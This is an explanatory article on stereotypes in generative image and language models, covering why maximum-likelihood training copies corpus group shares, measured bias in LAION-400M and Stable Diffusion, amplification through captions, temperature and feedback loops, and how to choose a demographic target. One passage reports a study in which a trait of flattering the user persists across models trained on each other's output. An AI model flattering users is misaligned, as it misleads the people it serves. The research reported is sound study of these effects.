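# Specifying fairness and inclusion in generative models trained on stereotyped data

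## What a generative model learns from its data, and why fairness is not part of it

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures, sound or video resembling a large collection of examples. Chatbots use generative models of language, and image generators turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers gather a training corpus (text, or images with captions) and adjust the model's numerical parameters until its outputs resemble that corpus. They do not write rules for what an engineer or a wedding looks like. Stereotypes about who does which job are common in the corpus, so they also appear in the outputs. Researchers who work on fairness and inclusion in generative models study whether developers can specify a different pattern precisely enough to train a model toward it.

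### Training and sampling

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution. It assigns a probability to every possible output and generates by drawing outputs at random in proportion to those probabilities. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training as bringing the model's distribution, q, as close as possible to the data distribution, p.

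The standard way to do this is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters that make the corpus as probable as possible under the model. For a corpus of N examples x₁ to x_N, training maximizes

(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ).

The logarithm turns a product of many tiny probabilities into a sum that a computer can handle. The negative of that sum is the loss, which training reduces.

A language model assigns probabilities one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "The engineer picked up" is followed by "his" four times as often as "her" in the corpus, a model that makes "his" four times as probable gets a lower loss on those passages than a model that gives the two words equal probability. To generate text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities,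 appends it and repeats.

Diffusion models, which drive today's leading generative systems according to Lu (2026) in *Generative Models*, work differently. During training, software adds random noise to a picture in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to remove the noise, using the caption as an additional input. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The loss measures how well the network removes noise, so it looks different from the formula above, but a perfect score gives the same result. In the extreme case, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a diffusion model that fits its finite training set exactly can only reproduce its training samples.

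### Why the lowest loss is a copy of the corpus

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The divergence is the sum of two parts, −Σ p(x) log q(x) and Σ p(x) log p(x). The first is the loss averaged over the data distribution. The second depends only on the data, so changing the model does not affect it. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as lowering the divergence. Lai and colleagues state this result as a lemma.

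The divergence KL(p ‖ q) is also never negative. Because log t is never larger than t − 1, the sum Σ p(x) log [q(x)/p(x)], which is the negative of the divergence, is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which cannot exceed zero. The divergence equals zero only when q and p agree everywhere, so the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the data's.

Take a corpus of 1,000 captioned pictures of engineers, 800 showing men and 200 showing women, and 1,000 pictures of nurses, 100 showing men and 900 showing women. Ignore everything about a picture except its caption and the gender a viewer would assign to the person in it. If w is the share of women that the model produces for "an engineer", its average loss on the engineer pictures is

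−0.2 log w − 0.8 log (1 − w).

The slope of this curve is zero at w = 0.2. Four values of w, with natural logarithms, give these scores:

| Women among generated engineers | Average loss | Excess over the minimum (the KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | infinite |
| 5% | 0.640 | 0.140 |
| 20% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.193 |

A perfectly trained model matches the shares in its corpus, so it shows women in 20% of its engineer pictures and 90% of its nurse pictures. Maximum likelihood training treats any other share as an error. For engineers, it penalizes an equal split more than a drop to 5% women, a quarter of the corpus share.

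The infinite entry arises because, as Lai and colleagues note, the divergence becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that the data contain. The objective therefore keeps the model from excluding women engineers entirely, but it does not protect people who never appear in the corpus. If none of the 1,000 engineers uses a wheelchair, the model minimizes the divergence by giving zero probability to an engineer in a wheelchair.

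The 20% figure describes the corpus. It may or may not match the share of women among working engineers in some country, and the loss has no term that measures the difference. In describing its work on the data for its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI acknowledged that generative models are trained to match the distribution of their training data, including its biases.

Real models only approach this optimum. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe that a language model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly. But a coarse feature, such as how often one kind of answer occurs, is much easier to match, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answers, and those answers are right only 60%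 of the time. Shifting some probability away from them would lower the loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Models trained only by maximum likelihood and answering in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, which means that their probabilities matched the observed frequencies. The questions had right answers and did not concern gender, so applying the result to group shares is an inference. It seems a fair one, because a model that showed women in half its engineer pictures, when the corpus showed them in a fifth, could lower its loss by the same kind of shift.

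### What preference training adds

Most chatbots go through a further stage, preference training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual recipe: people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, a second model learns from these choices to give each answer a score (the reward), and training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers also hold the model near its starting point. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes the common device, a penalty on the KL divergence from an earlier version of the model, so that training maximizes

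average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ earlier model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

This stage moves the model away from the corpus and toward whatever the raters preferred. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it systematically broke the calibration they had measured. If the raters never considered who appears in the answers, any change the reward makes to the group shares is incidental, while the penalty pulls the shares toward those the model already had.

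Fairness therefore has to be added through an extra term in the loss, a change to the data or an intervention after training. Someone must choose which groups to count, what share each should have and how much likelihood to give up. In the engineer example, moving from 20% to 50% lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.193 per picture. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers often treat fairness as a separate constraint rather than as a design goal on a par with output quality. They blame unreliable evaluation. The loss may also be a cause, because it already measures quality in the sense of resemblance to the data.

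### Open prompts and two kinds of skew

The problem is clearest with open prompts, which leave a person's gender, race or other group unstated, such as "a CEO" or "a photo of a person". When a user asks for "an engineer" rather than "a woman engineer", the model has to supply the gender, and it does so from the frequencies it has learned. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, gave the image generator Stable Diffusion XL the prompt "a photo of a person" 10,000 times. Their classifier, which assigns gender and race from appearance, labeled 65% of the people as men. It labeled 47% as White, 33% as Black, 5% as Indian and 3% as Asian.

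Naming a group in the prompt does not remove every stereotype. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi et al., 2022) found stereotypes in response to both prompts that mentioned identity and prompts that avoided it. But the question of how often to depict each group arises when the prompt leaves the group open, because many different people would satisfy the request.

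Two separate things can go wrong with the shares. Representation skew means that a group appears more or less often overall than some chosen target. Association skew means that a group appears more often with some roles or traits than with others. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, give formal definitions for both, under the names representation bias and association bias. They worked on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions and generates nothing, but the definitions carry over:

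- Representation skew is the largest gap, over all groups, between the target share and the actual share.
- Association skew is the largest gap, over all groups and roles, between the frequency of a role among members of a group and its frequency among everyone else.

The 2,000 pictures of engineers and nurses have a much larger association skew than representation skew. Women appear in 1,100 of them, or 55%, so the representation skew is 5 percentage points against a target of equal shares, which few people would notice. But 800 of the 900 men are engineers (89%), compared with 200 of the 1,100 women (18%), so the association skew is about 71 points. An audit that only counted women across the whole corpus would miss this association and pass the corpus.

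Conversely, if women had made up 20% of the engineers and 20% of the nurses, the association skew would have been zero and the representation skew 30 points.

Association skew and representation skew also differ in whether a specification has to set a target. Association skew needs none, because it is zero when group and role are statistically independent. Representation skew can be calculated only once someone supplies a target, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues deliberately leave theirs open because the desired shares may vary with the context.

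### Fairness and inclusion

Fairness here concerns how a generative model treats different groups, including how often it shows each group and how well it depicts them. A model could show men and women equally often and still draw the women badly. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) proves that a model can satisfy existing fairness criteria while fitting one group's data far worse than another's.

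Inclusion concerns whether people appear at all, and whether they appear as they would recognize themselves. Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020) made an early formal distinction between inclusion and matching group shares in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, which studied systems that pick a set of results from a larger pool, as image search does. Their diversity score measures how close the set comes to a target distribution over socially relevant groups. Their inclusion score measures how well a result represents a particular user, from −1 (the user finds it stereotypical) through 0 (the user finds little or nothing of themselves in it) to 1 (it represents them well).

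They illustrate the gap between diversity and inclusion with a set of pictures for "construction worker". The set is diverse because it shows people of several genders. But the men stand on realistic modern building sites, while the women and people of other genders appear as nostalgic historical figures, toys, clip art or passive figures. A woman who works in construction would see women in these pictures but would not see herself represented. Similarly, a developer could give the engineer pictures an exact 50% gender split and satisfy a demand about shares without doing anything for inclusion.

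### Why stereotyped output counts as a harm

Even when a model only repeats what its corpus contains, researchers usually argue that it can cause representational harm. Such harm is damage to how people perceive a group and what standing they grant it, as distinct from the loss of a job or a loan. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stereotyping, demeaning and erasure.

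Experimental evidence indicates that stereotyped pictures affect the judgments of people who see them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of financial managers; 85% showed White men. One hundred participants chose, from six faces of different race and gender, the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. The pictures were shown three at a time for 1.5 seconds. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change.

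AlDahoul and colleagues ran a similar test in which participants saw a set of six faces and then estimated, for instance, what percentage of people in a profession are men. Stereotyped sets increased bias on three of four questions relative to seeing no pictures, and more varied sets reduced it on all four. Both experiments used older image models and measured judgments soon after exposure, so they do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it changes hiring decisions. The effect is not unique to AI. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, participants who worked with online images of occupations reported stronger gender associations than those who worked with text.

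Erasure is harder to test in this way because the relevant content is missing. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, describe two forms of erasure. A system may leave a group out entirely, or depict it with the symbols of a more dominant group. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected failures of image generators from participants in the Global South. One participant, from Karnataka in southern India, pointed out that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies.

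Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that an output alone is not enough to show erasure. Showing it also requires comparing the output with an alternative that would do less to reproduce an unjust pattern, and choosing that alternative is a moral judgment.

People who agree that stereotyped output does harm still disagree about the remedy. AlDahoul and colleagues call equal shares perhaps the most intuitive target. Others want models to depict groups accurately. Engelmann and Susser object that many groups lack the fixed boundaries that accuracy would require, that it is unclear who has the authority to decide what misrepresents a group, and that even an accurate picture can help keep a harmful hierarchy in place. Vladimirova and colleagues add the practical concern that, whatever the target, some corrections replace biased content with refusals or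 produce pictures and text that do not fit their context.

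## How stereotypes pass from the corpus to the output and back

For years, researchers could only estimate from small samples how closely real models match the group shares of their training corpus, because nobody had counted the people in a web-scale corpus. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) counted the people in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web.

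### What LAION-400M contains

A detection program drew a box around every person it detected. The researchers discarded boxes too small for anyone to judge gender, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. A classifier then assigned each box a perceived gender and a perceived race or ethnicity, though even two human annotators often disagreed about race. About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Only 17% of the pictures show both, so most captions accompany people of a single gender. About 28% of the boxes show White people, roughly four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no usable cue to race in more than half of the boxes.

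The researchers then selected captions containing any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole corpus. The share of men was 57% above its baseline. The share of people labeled Black was 51% above, and the share labeled Middle Eastern was 206% above, or about three times the baseline. The Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian shares were 13% to 20% above, while the White and East Asian shares were both 22% below. These are relative differences, and the one for Middle Eastern people starts from a small number. A caption with a crime word may also describe a victim or an actor, but training pairs the word with the picture regardless.

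### How much of this reaches the models

To test for transfer, Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words that describe people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and calculated two numbers for each. The first is the share of women in corpus pictures that have the word in their caption and show only men or only women. For Stable Diffusion, the second is the share of women in about 100 pictures generated from a prompt such as "A picture of a sailor". For CLIP, which doesn't generate pictures, the second is how much more closely the model matches the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. They then fitted a straight line to predict the second number from the first.

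The linear fit accounts for 63% to 64% of the variance in gender bias in two versions of Stable Diffusion, and for 57% to 71% in CLIP, depending on which pictures are used as the probe. The researchers therefore conclude that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias.

The percentage measures how well the corpus predicts differences between words. Guessing each word's share of women from its share in the corpus gives 60–70% less squared error than guessing the same share for every word. This does not mean that the data cause 60–70% of the skew for "sailor", or that the model's skew is as large as the corpus's. If a generator doubled every word's distance from an equal split, the corpus would still predict 100% of its bias, because the points would lie on a straight line.

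The remainder probably has several sources. Girrbach and colleagues point to indirect association, in which a word picks up a gender from other words that often appear beside it. Curves fit one to three points better than a straight line. Part of the remainder may be an artifact of the test, because Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of a larger collection, LAION-5B, and a share estimated from 100 pictures has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The model itself may also amplify the bias.

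The same test gave no clear result for race, because too few people who are not White appear with any given word to estimate each group's share. At the corpus's average rates, 100 people captioned "sailor" would include about 28 labeled White, 7 labeled Black and a few from each of the other groups.

The models are old, with the two Stable Diffusion versions dating from 2022 and the CLIP models trained on a collection published in 2021. Repeating the test on a newer generator requires access to its corpus, which the leading commercial developers generally do not publish.

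### Do models exaggerate their data?

Early studies reported that the output of image generators was more skewed than the real world. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared DALL·E 2 and an early Stable Diffusion with US labor statistics for 43 occupations. The share of women in the images was within 5 percentage points of the labor figure for only eight occupations in DALL·E 2 and seven in Stable Diffusion. DALL·E 2 showed almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers.

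Newer models show a similar pattern for men's jobs. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison for 365 occupations and five models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families. Depending on the model, the men's share increased in 79% to 88% of the occupations where men are the majority of the workforce, while the women's share increased in only 41% to 64% of those where women are the majority.

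Comparing a model's output with labor statistics cannot show whether the model amplifies its corpus. Web pictures of engineers may already show fewer women than the profession employs, so a model that copied them faithfully would appear to exaggerate. A comparison with the corpus itself also seems, at first, to show amplification. AlDahoul and colleagues found men and women equally often in a sample of 88,714 pictures from LAION-5B, whereas Stable Diffusion XL had shown mostly men in their test.

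That result is odd, given that training rewards a model for matching its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, set out to explain it. For each of 62 occupations they measured amplification as

|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in training pictures whose captions mention the occupation. If 25% of the training engineers and 10% of the generated ones are women, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

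However, the prompts did not specify gender ("A photo of the face of an engineer"), while 59.5% of the captions did. Caption writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected. They stated it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones.

This habit is enough to produce the paradox on its own. If the 1,000 engineers used earlier, 800 men and 200 women, were captioned at the mechanics' rates, removing every caption that states a gender would leave 560 men and 64 women. Women make up 20% of the whole set but would make up only 10% of the pictures with open captions. Because an open prompt resembles an open caption, a model that copied its corpus perfectly would show women in 10% of its images for the prompt "an engineer". Comparing that share with the 20% in the whole set would wrongly count it as amplification.

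Seshadri and colleagues corrected for the mismatch in steps:

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording and without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions themselves as the prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions without gender words | 2.05 |

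Wording matters even when it doesn't indicate gender, because the same word can refer to different kinds of people. Captions with "president" include the heads of companies and sports clubs, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly yields heads of state. The figure of 0.68 understates what the model adds, since a caption that says "female mechanic" largely determines the gender shown, and the model followed such words 98% of the time. The figure of 2.05 is a better estimate for prompts that leave gender open.

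The unexplained amplification averaged 4.35 points over four prompt templates, but it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". One possible cause is CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to encode prompts and whose training corpus is not public. Small changes in wording also change the gender shares a great deal. Women made up 9.4% of the pictures for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65.1% for "A photo of an attorney at work".

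The correction makes no difference to users, because a request for an engineer still returns a woman one time in ten. It matters more to developers who want to change that ratio. They could balance men and women across a whole corpus and still get skewed results from prompts that don't specify gender, if most of the images of women have captions that say "woman".

### How sampling alone can amplify

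A language model that had learned the corpus shares exactly could still exaggerate them when it generates text. Most programs let the developer set a temperature, T, which changes how the program draws the next token. An option with probability p gets the new probability

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all the options. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, likely options gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and developers often choose such settings because the text becomes more predictable. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the likeliest option.

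At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. If the model's choice of gender for an engineer is a single draw with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.64 and 0.04 before rescaling, and 94% and 6% after it. The same settings push the nurses in the opposite direction:

| Temperature | Women among engineers | Women among nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 99% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |

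The association between gender and job therefore grows even though the model's parameters have not changed. The numbers are only a rough guide, because many tokens in real text relate to gender and preference training can shift a chatbot's word frequencies away from those of human text in other ways. The calculation does not apply directly to diffusion models, because they do not sample tokens.

### When outputs become training data

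People publish generated pictures and text on the web, where developers collect data for the next training corpus. This loop can amplify imbalances in how often each group appears. *Data Feedback Loops*, by Taori and Hashimoto, reports that the degree of amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training distribution.

Suppose, in the engineer example, that each model learns its corpus perfectly, generates at T = 0.5, and supplies the entire corpus for the next. The odds of a man start at 4 to 1 and square every round, to 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, then 65,536 to 1. Even at T = 0.9, five rounds turn an 80/20 split into about 91/9. At T = 1, the expected split stays at 80/20, but the actual split drifts by chance. With 1,000 new pictures per round, each share would typically be about 8 percentage points above or below its starting value after 40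 rounds. This drift can reduce a small group to zero, and the group cannot come back because no later model sees an example of it.

Experimental results are more mixed. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to replace between 20% and 100% of the images in two existing datasets, the larger of which had about 2.8 million images. They then trained CLIP-type and captioning models on the altered datasets. Across measures of gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone, bias rose in some cases and fell in others. They suggest that the original images already carried the same biases, and that the models learned less about group features from generated people because their faces were blurred.

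Chen and colleagues' design may also have favored a mild result. They used the original captions as prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues found hardly any amplification under that condition, but people on the web write many open prompts. Chen and colleagues also ran only one round.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, ran longer chains, in which each image generator learned from the samples of the one before it. The chains ran for 40 generations on two sets of digits, colored to create artificial majority and minority groups, and for five to ten generations on two sets of faces, CelebA and FairFace. On CelebA, where the groups were men and women, the minority group's share of the generated faces fell to 0%. On FairFace, which its makers had balanced by race and gender, the generated faces kept that balance while the image quality deteriorated. On one set of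 digits, the generators drifted toward a shape like an 8 in both colors, with little effect on the groups. Which group disappears seems to depend on which image the chain happens to converge on.

The CelebA result shows how complete the loss can be, but the conditions were extreme. Every synthetic picture came from the preceding model, and the face generators' output lost its value as training data within one to five generations. No developer would knowingly continue such a chain. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline.

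*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, August 2026) tests how training a language model on its own output affects fairness. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions, then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated. In one version, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest at a temperature of 0.9. After each round, the model picked a person's profession from two options, and the researchers compared its success rates for men and women. Their score is the squared difference between the two rates, averaged over professions.

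The gap score rose from 13.18 before the first round to 19.38 after the fifth. The growing disparities followed familiar stereotypes, with the model doing relatively better on women who were nurses and on men who were professors. Over the same rounds, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 16.07 to 10.55, so by this standard the model was improving. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness worsens before the usual warning signs appear.

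The first round supports them because the gap score had already reached 15.84, while the score on a standard multiple-choice exam of general knowledge had barely changed. The later rounds are less convincing. Perplexity was calculated on each round's own training text, and a model can easily predict its own prose. The exam score also fell from 42% to 32% over those rounds, which is itself a warning sign.

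In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The gap score rose to 18.82 in the second round and fell back to 13.45 by the fifth. By then the exam score was 24.6%, about what random guessing would get on four-option questions, and the model also chose the right profession less often. The gap therefore probably shrank because the model was failing. When each round started from the same model instead of the previous round's, the model lost less general knowledge, but the gap scores still ended near 18 and 19.

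### Does a correction survive the loop?

Suppose a developer gets a generator to show equal numbers of men and women as engineers. Whether the next generation of models does the same depends on what its training corpus contains besides this generator's output.

In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) tested how gender stereotyping changes when a model repeatedly builds on its own output, without retraining. They gave Gemma-2-2b 50 starting instructions with a low, medium or high level of stereotyping, had it write five new instructions from each, and fed the results back for three generations. On a measure based on similarity of meaning, the low series rose from 0.080 to 0.109 and the high one fell from 0.273 to 0.203. They interpret this as movement toward a level inherent in the model, between 0.11 and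 0.13, but three generations are too few to confirm that, as the high series was still far from that range. On a second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs, the low series rose by 71% while the high one hardly changed. On both measures, a starting set with little stereotyping became more stereotyped when an uncorrected model extended it.

A trait trained into the generator itself lasts better. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or flattery of the user, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. Usually the trait faded or stayed level. With enough data it held steady for as many as 20 cycles, even though each cycle restarted from the original model, so only the text carried the trait forward. When the models learned from generated documents,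 the trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. It grew reliably only under a form of preference training that continued from the previous model's parameters and treated that model's answers as the better ones. None of the seven traits is a group share, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests that a correction trained into one model could pass to models trained on its output.

An exactly equal split between two options stays equal at any temperature, because neither is more likely than the other. But at T = 0.5, a split of 52 to 48 becomes 54 to 46 after one round and about 93 to 7 after five, so a correction that is slightly off target wears away even if every model learns perfectly.

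Real data slowed the collapse in Wyllie and colleagues' chains of models, but it also brings back the stereotypes that the developer removed. Suppose a developer has corrected a model so that 50% of the engineers in its pictures are women, and each new corpus is half the previous model's pictures and half web pictures in which 20% of engineers are women. The share of women drops to 35% in the next model, 27.5% in the second, and under 24% in the third.

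One remedy is to repeat the correction in every generation. Wyllie and colleagues tested this by drawing each training batch from a pool 25% to 33% larger than the batch and filling it, as far as possible, with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. Applying this method to the generators preserved the balance of groups better on all four datasets. The groups still did not reach equal shares on CelebA, because the collapse was too strong. Large disparities between races remained on FairFace, because the generators produced too few faces from the smallest groups to fill the quotas.

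## Choosing the target: equal shares, the population, the workforce or no target

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six frontier language models 30 times each to create a CEO in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between two categories would give 50%. Someone might also argue that there should be no target percentage. The outputs cannot show which of these positions is right, and Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem.

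Even the lowest of the six shares is far above all three target figures, so this result misses the target whichever one is chosen. Only someone who wants women overrepresented on purpose, or who rejects targets altogether, could be content with it. The choice would matter for a model that made 35% of its chief executives women, which is close to the workforce figure but about 30% fewer women than matching the population would require.

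Most existing definitions of fairness concern decisions about real people, such as who gets a loan, and compare approval rates or error rates between groups. Zheng and colleagues examined thirteen such criteria and found that none yields a target for invented people. An invented chief executive has no gender until the model writes one, so there is no true gender for the model to get wrong.

### Four decisions behind a target

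Census figures describe a population. According to Zheng and colleagues, turning them into a standard for a model's outputs requires four decisions, which they call commitments.

The evaluator first states what the model is distributing and for what use. Zheng and colleagues say that a model given the same request many times distributes the chance of being depicted in a role. They assume an ordinary present-day request that is not meant to simulate a workforce, reconstruct the past or address a particular audience.

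On whose representation counts, they argue that a prompt for a CEO in the United States names a society, so the people who live there have a claim to appear, and leaving some of them out of a role needs a reason. They give current chief executives no special standing.

The evaluator then divides the weight among the people who count. Zheng and colleagues see no reason to favor anyone, so they give every resident equal weight, and each group's target is its share of the population.

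Finally, the evaluator needs data and a list of categories. For the United States, Zheng and colleagues used UN population estimates for sex, the census for race and ethnicity, and a national health survey for sexual orientation. None of these sources fits perfectly. The UN figures record sex, while a story conveys gender, and the health survey covers only adults.

Because this reasoning does not depend on the role, it gives the same target for chief executives, nurses and cleaners, and so requires an association skew of zero. A workforce target requires a skew, since women are a small minority of engineers and a large majority of nurses. An auditor can therefore calculate association skew without a target, but must choose one before calling the skew a fault.

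Zheng and colleagues name two further premises needed to infer unfairness from a gap between outputs and target. The first is that unfairness, for this kind of output, is distance from the fully justified target. The second is that the measured score is a good enough substitute for that distance. The score could be a poor substitute because the sample of outputs is too small, the data describe the public badly, or a better argument would have produced a different target. A larger sample would help only with the first of these three problems.

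### Does the population have a better claim than the workforce?

Zheng and colleagues argue against using workforce shares because they result from schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination. The statistics combine these influences into one number, so they can't be used to determine which differences ought to carry over into fiction. A character can do a chief executive's work convincingly without having the gender of most chief executives. A developer who adopts the workforce figure is therefore making fidelity to the present labor market a goal and needs a reason for it, such as simulating a workforce or reconstructing a historical one.

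Zheng and colleagues accept that residence also has a history, since borders, migration and citizenship law shape who lives in a country. But they argue that living in a country makes a person part of the society the prompt names, while holding a job only shows that the person got it.

But "a CEO in the United States" names an occupation as plainly as it names a country. Zheng and colleagues concede that the wording does not require their reading and that they adopt it as a premise. Their argument depends mostly on their first decision, which is to treat the chance of being depicted as a chief executive as the thing being distributed. Given that decision, restricting the chance to people who already are chief executives looks arbitrary. Someone who thinks the prompt asks for a typical American chief executive will reject that starting point, and the later steps give them no reason to reconsider.

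Ignoring the role also causes problems with age, which Zheng and colleagues did not test. The United States population includes children, so a target that matched it by age would include child executives, which nobody wants. The obvious fix is to count only people who could hold the role, but Zheng and colleagues note that this needs a separate defense. It also raises the question of whether a target for engineers should count only people with engineering degrees, and each such restriction brings the target closer to the workforce.

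A population target also requires choosing which population to match. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared neutral faces from eight image models with estimates for the world population, a reasonable choice when a prompt names no place. Four of the models substantially overrepresented men, and two produced more than 80% women. Zheng and colleagues list other candidates, including citizens, the intended audience, the speakers of a language and the people who use the system. In their preliminary test of one model, the prompt language affected the results, with women making up 68% of the characters when the prompts were in English and 43% when the same prompts were in Chinese.

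The argument shows that workforce statistics are not a neutral default. It supports population shares only for people who accept its premise about whom a prompt represents, and Zheng and colleagues do not claim that their target is the only defensible one.

### Equal shares and the list of categories

The best argument for equal shares is that small groups rarely appear when outputs match the population. American Indian and Alaska Native people make up 0.68% of US residents in the census table that Zheng and colleagues used. If a model matched that share exactly, a set of 100 characters would include no one from this group about half the time. The table has eight categories, so equal shares would raise the group to 12.5%. Anyone who wants people from every group to be able to find themselves in the outputs has good reason to prefer equal shares.

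But the result of equal shares depends on who drew up the list of categories. The Canadian table in the same study has thirteen, seven of which are Asian: South Asian, Chinese, Filipino, Southeast Asian, West Asian, Korean and Japanese. These seven groups make up 17% of the population but would get 54% of the outputs under equal shares. The 73% of Canadians whom the table classes as "not a visible minority" would get under 8%. If the statistical office merged the seven Asian categories into one, the Asian share of outputs would drop from 54% to 14%, even though the population was the same. Under a population target, it would stay at 17% however the categories were divided.

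This problem is easy to miss with gender because equal shares for two categories happen to be close to the actual shares in the population. Adding a third category for nonbinary people would lower the target for women from 50% to 33%.

Zheng and colleagues object that giving each category an equal share treats people unequally, since each member of a small group receives more weight than each member of a large one. A defender of equal shares can answer that visibility belongs to a group, and that a very small group may need more than its proportional share to be visible at all. A minimum share for each group would make small groups visible with less distortion, but someone would still have to list the groups, set a minimum for each, and decide whose share to reduce.

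### What changes when only the target changes

Zheng and colleagues built a test called AP-Bench to see how much the choice matters. Six models wrote stories and character sketches about a doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner in 12 places. Half the prompts left all demographic details open. The other half required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any answer. Thirty repetitions of each combination produced 51,840 texts. A separate language model recorded what each text explicitly stated about its main character.

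The score is a divergence that runs from 0, when outputs match the target exactly, to 1, when the outputs and the target have no category in common. The average divergence from population shares across race, religion and sexual orientation ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. Chance variation alone would have produced at most about 0.033.

These averages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because they leave out gender and come only from the prompts that required the other details. Without that requirement, the models rarely mentioned race, religion or orientation. Sexual orientation contributed the most, with scores from 0.776 to 0.933. In the surveys behind those targets, 94% to 98% of people are straight, so every model must have made at least three-quarters of its characters something else to score that high. The instruction may be partly responsible. Caption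 writers state gender more often when it is unexpected, and a model that has to state an orientation may likewise favor one that people usually mention.

Zheng and colleagues then kept the same texts and replaced the population targets with equal shares for every category. The averages fell only a little, to between 0.462 and 0.558, because large increases and decreases in individual scores partly cancelled out. The score for a single combination of place, role, format and attribute moved by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. They also tested cutoffs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, below which a combination counted as acceptable. Changing the target moved between 12.8% and 40.0% of the combinations, after weighting, from one side of the cutoff to the other.

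Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max swapped places in the ranking. This suggests that a buyer comparing models could almost ignore the choice between these two targets. The choice still matters to a developer checking how a model depicts teachers in Brazil.

Using the workforce as the target changes the results again. A model that makes every nurse and every engineer a woman is equally far from the population in both jobs, but it is close to the workforce for nurses and much further from it for engineers. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison on the US stories whose prompts left gender open and found all six models slightly further from the workforce than from the population.

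### Accuracy about the present world

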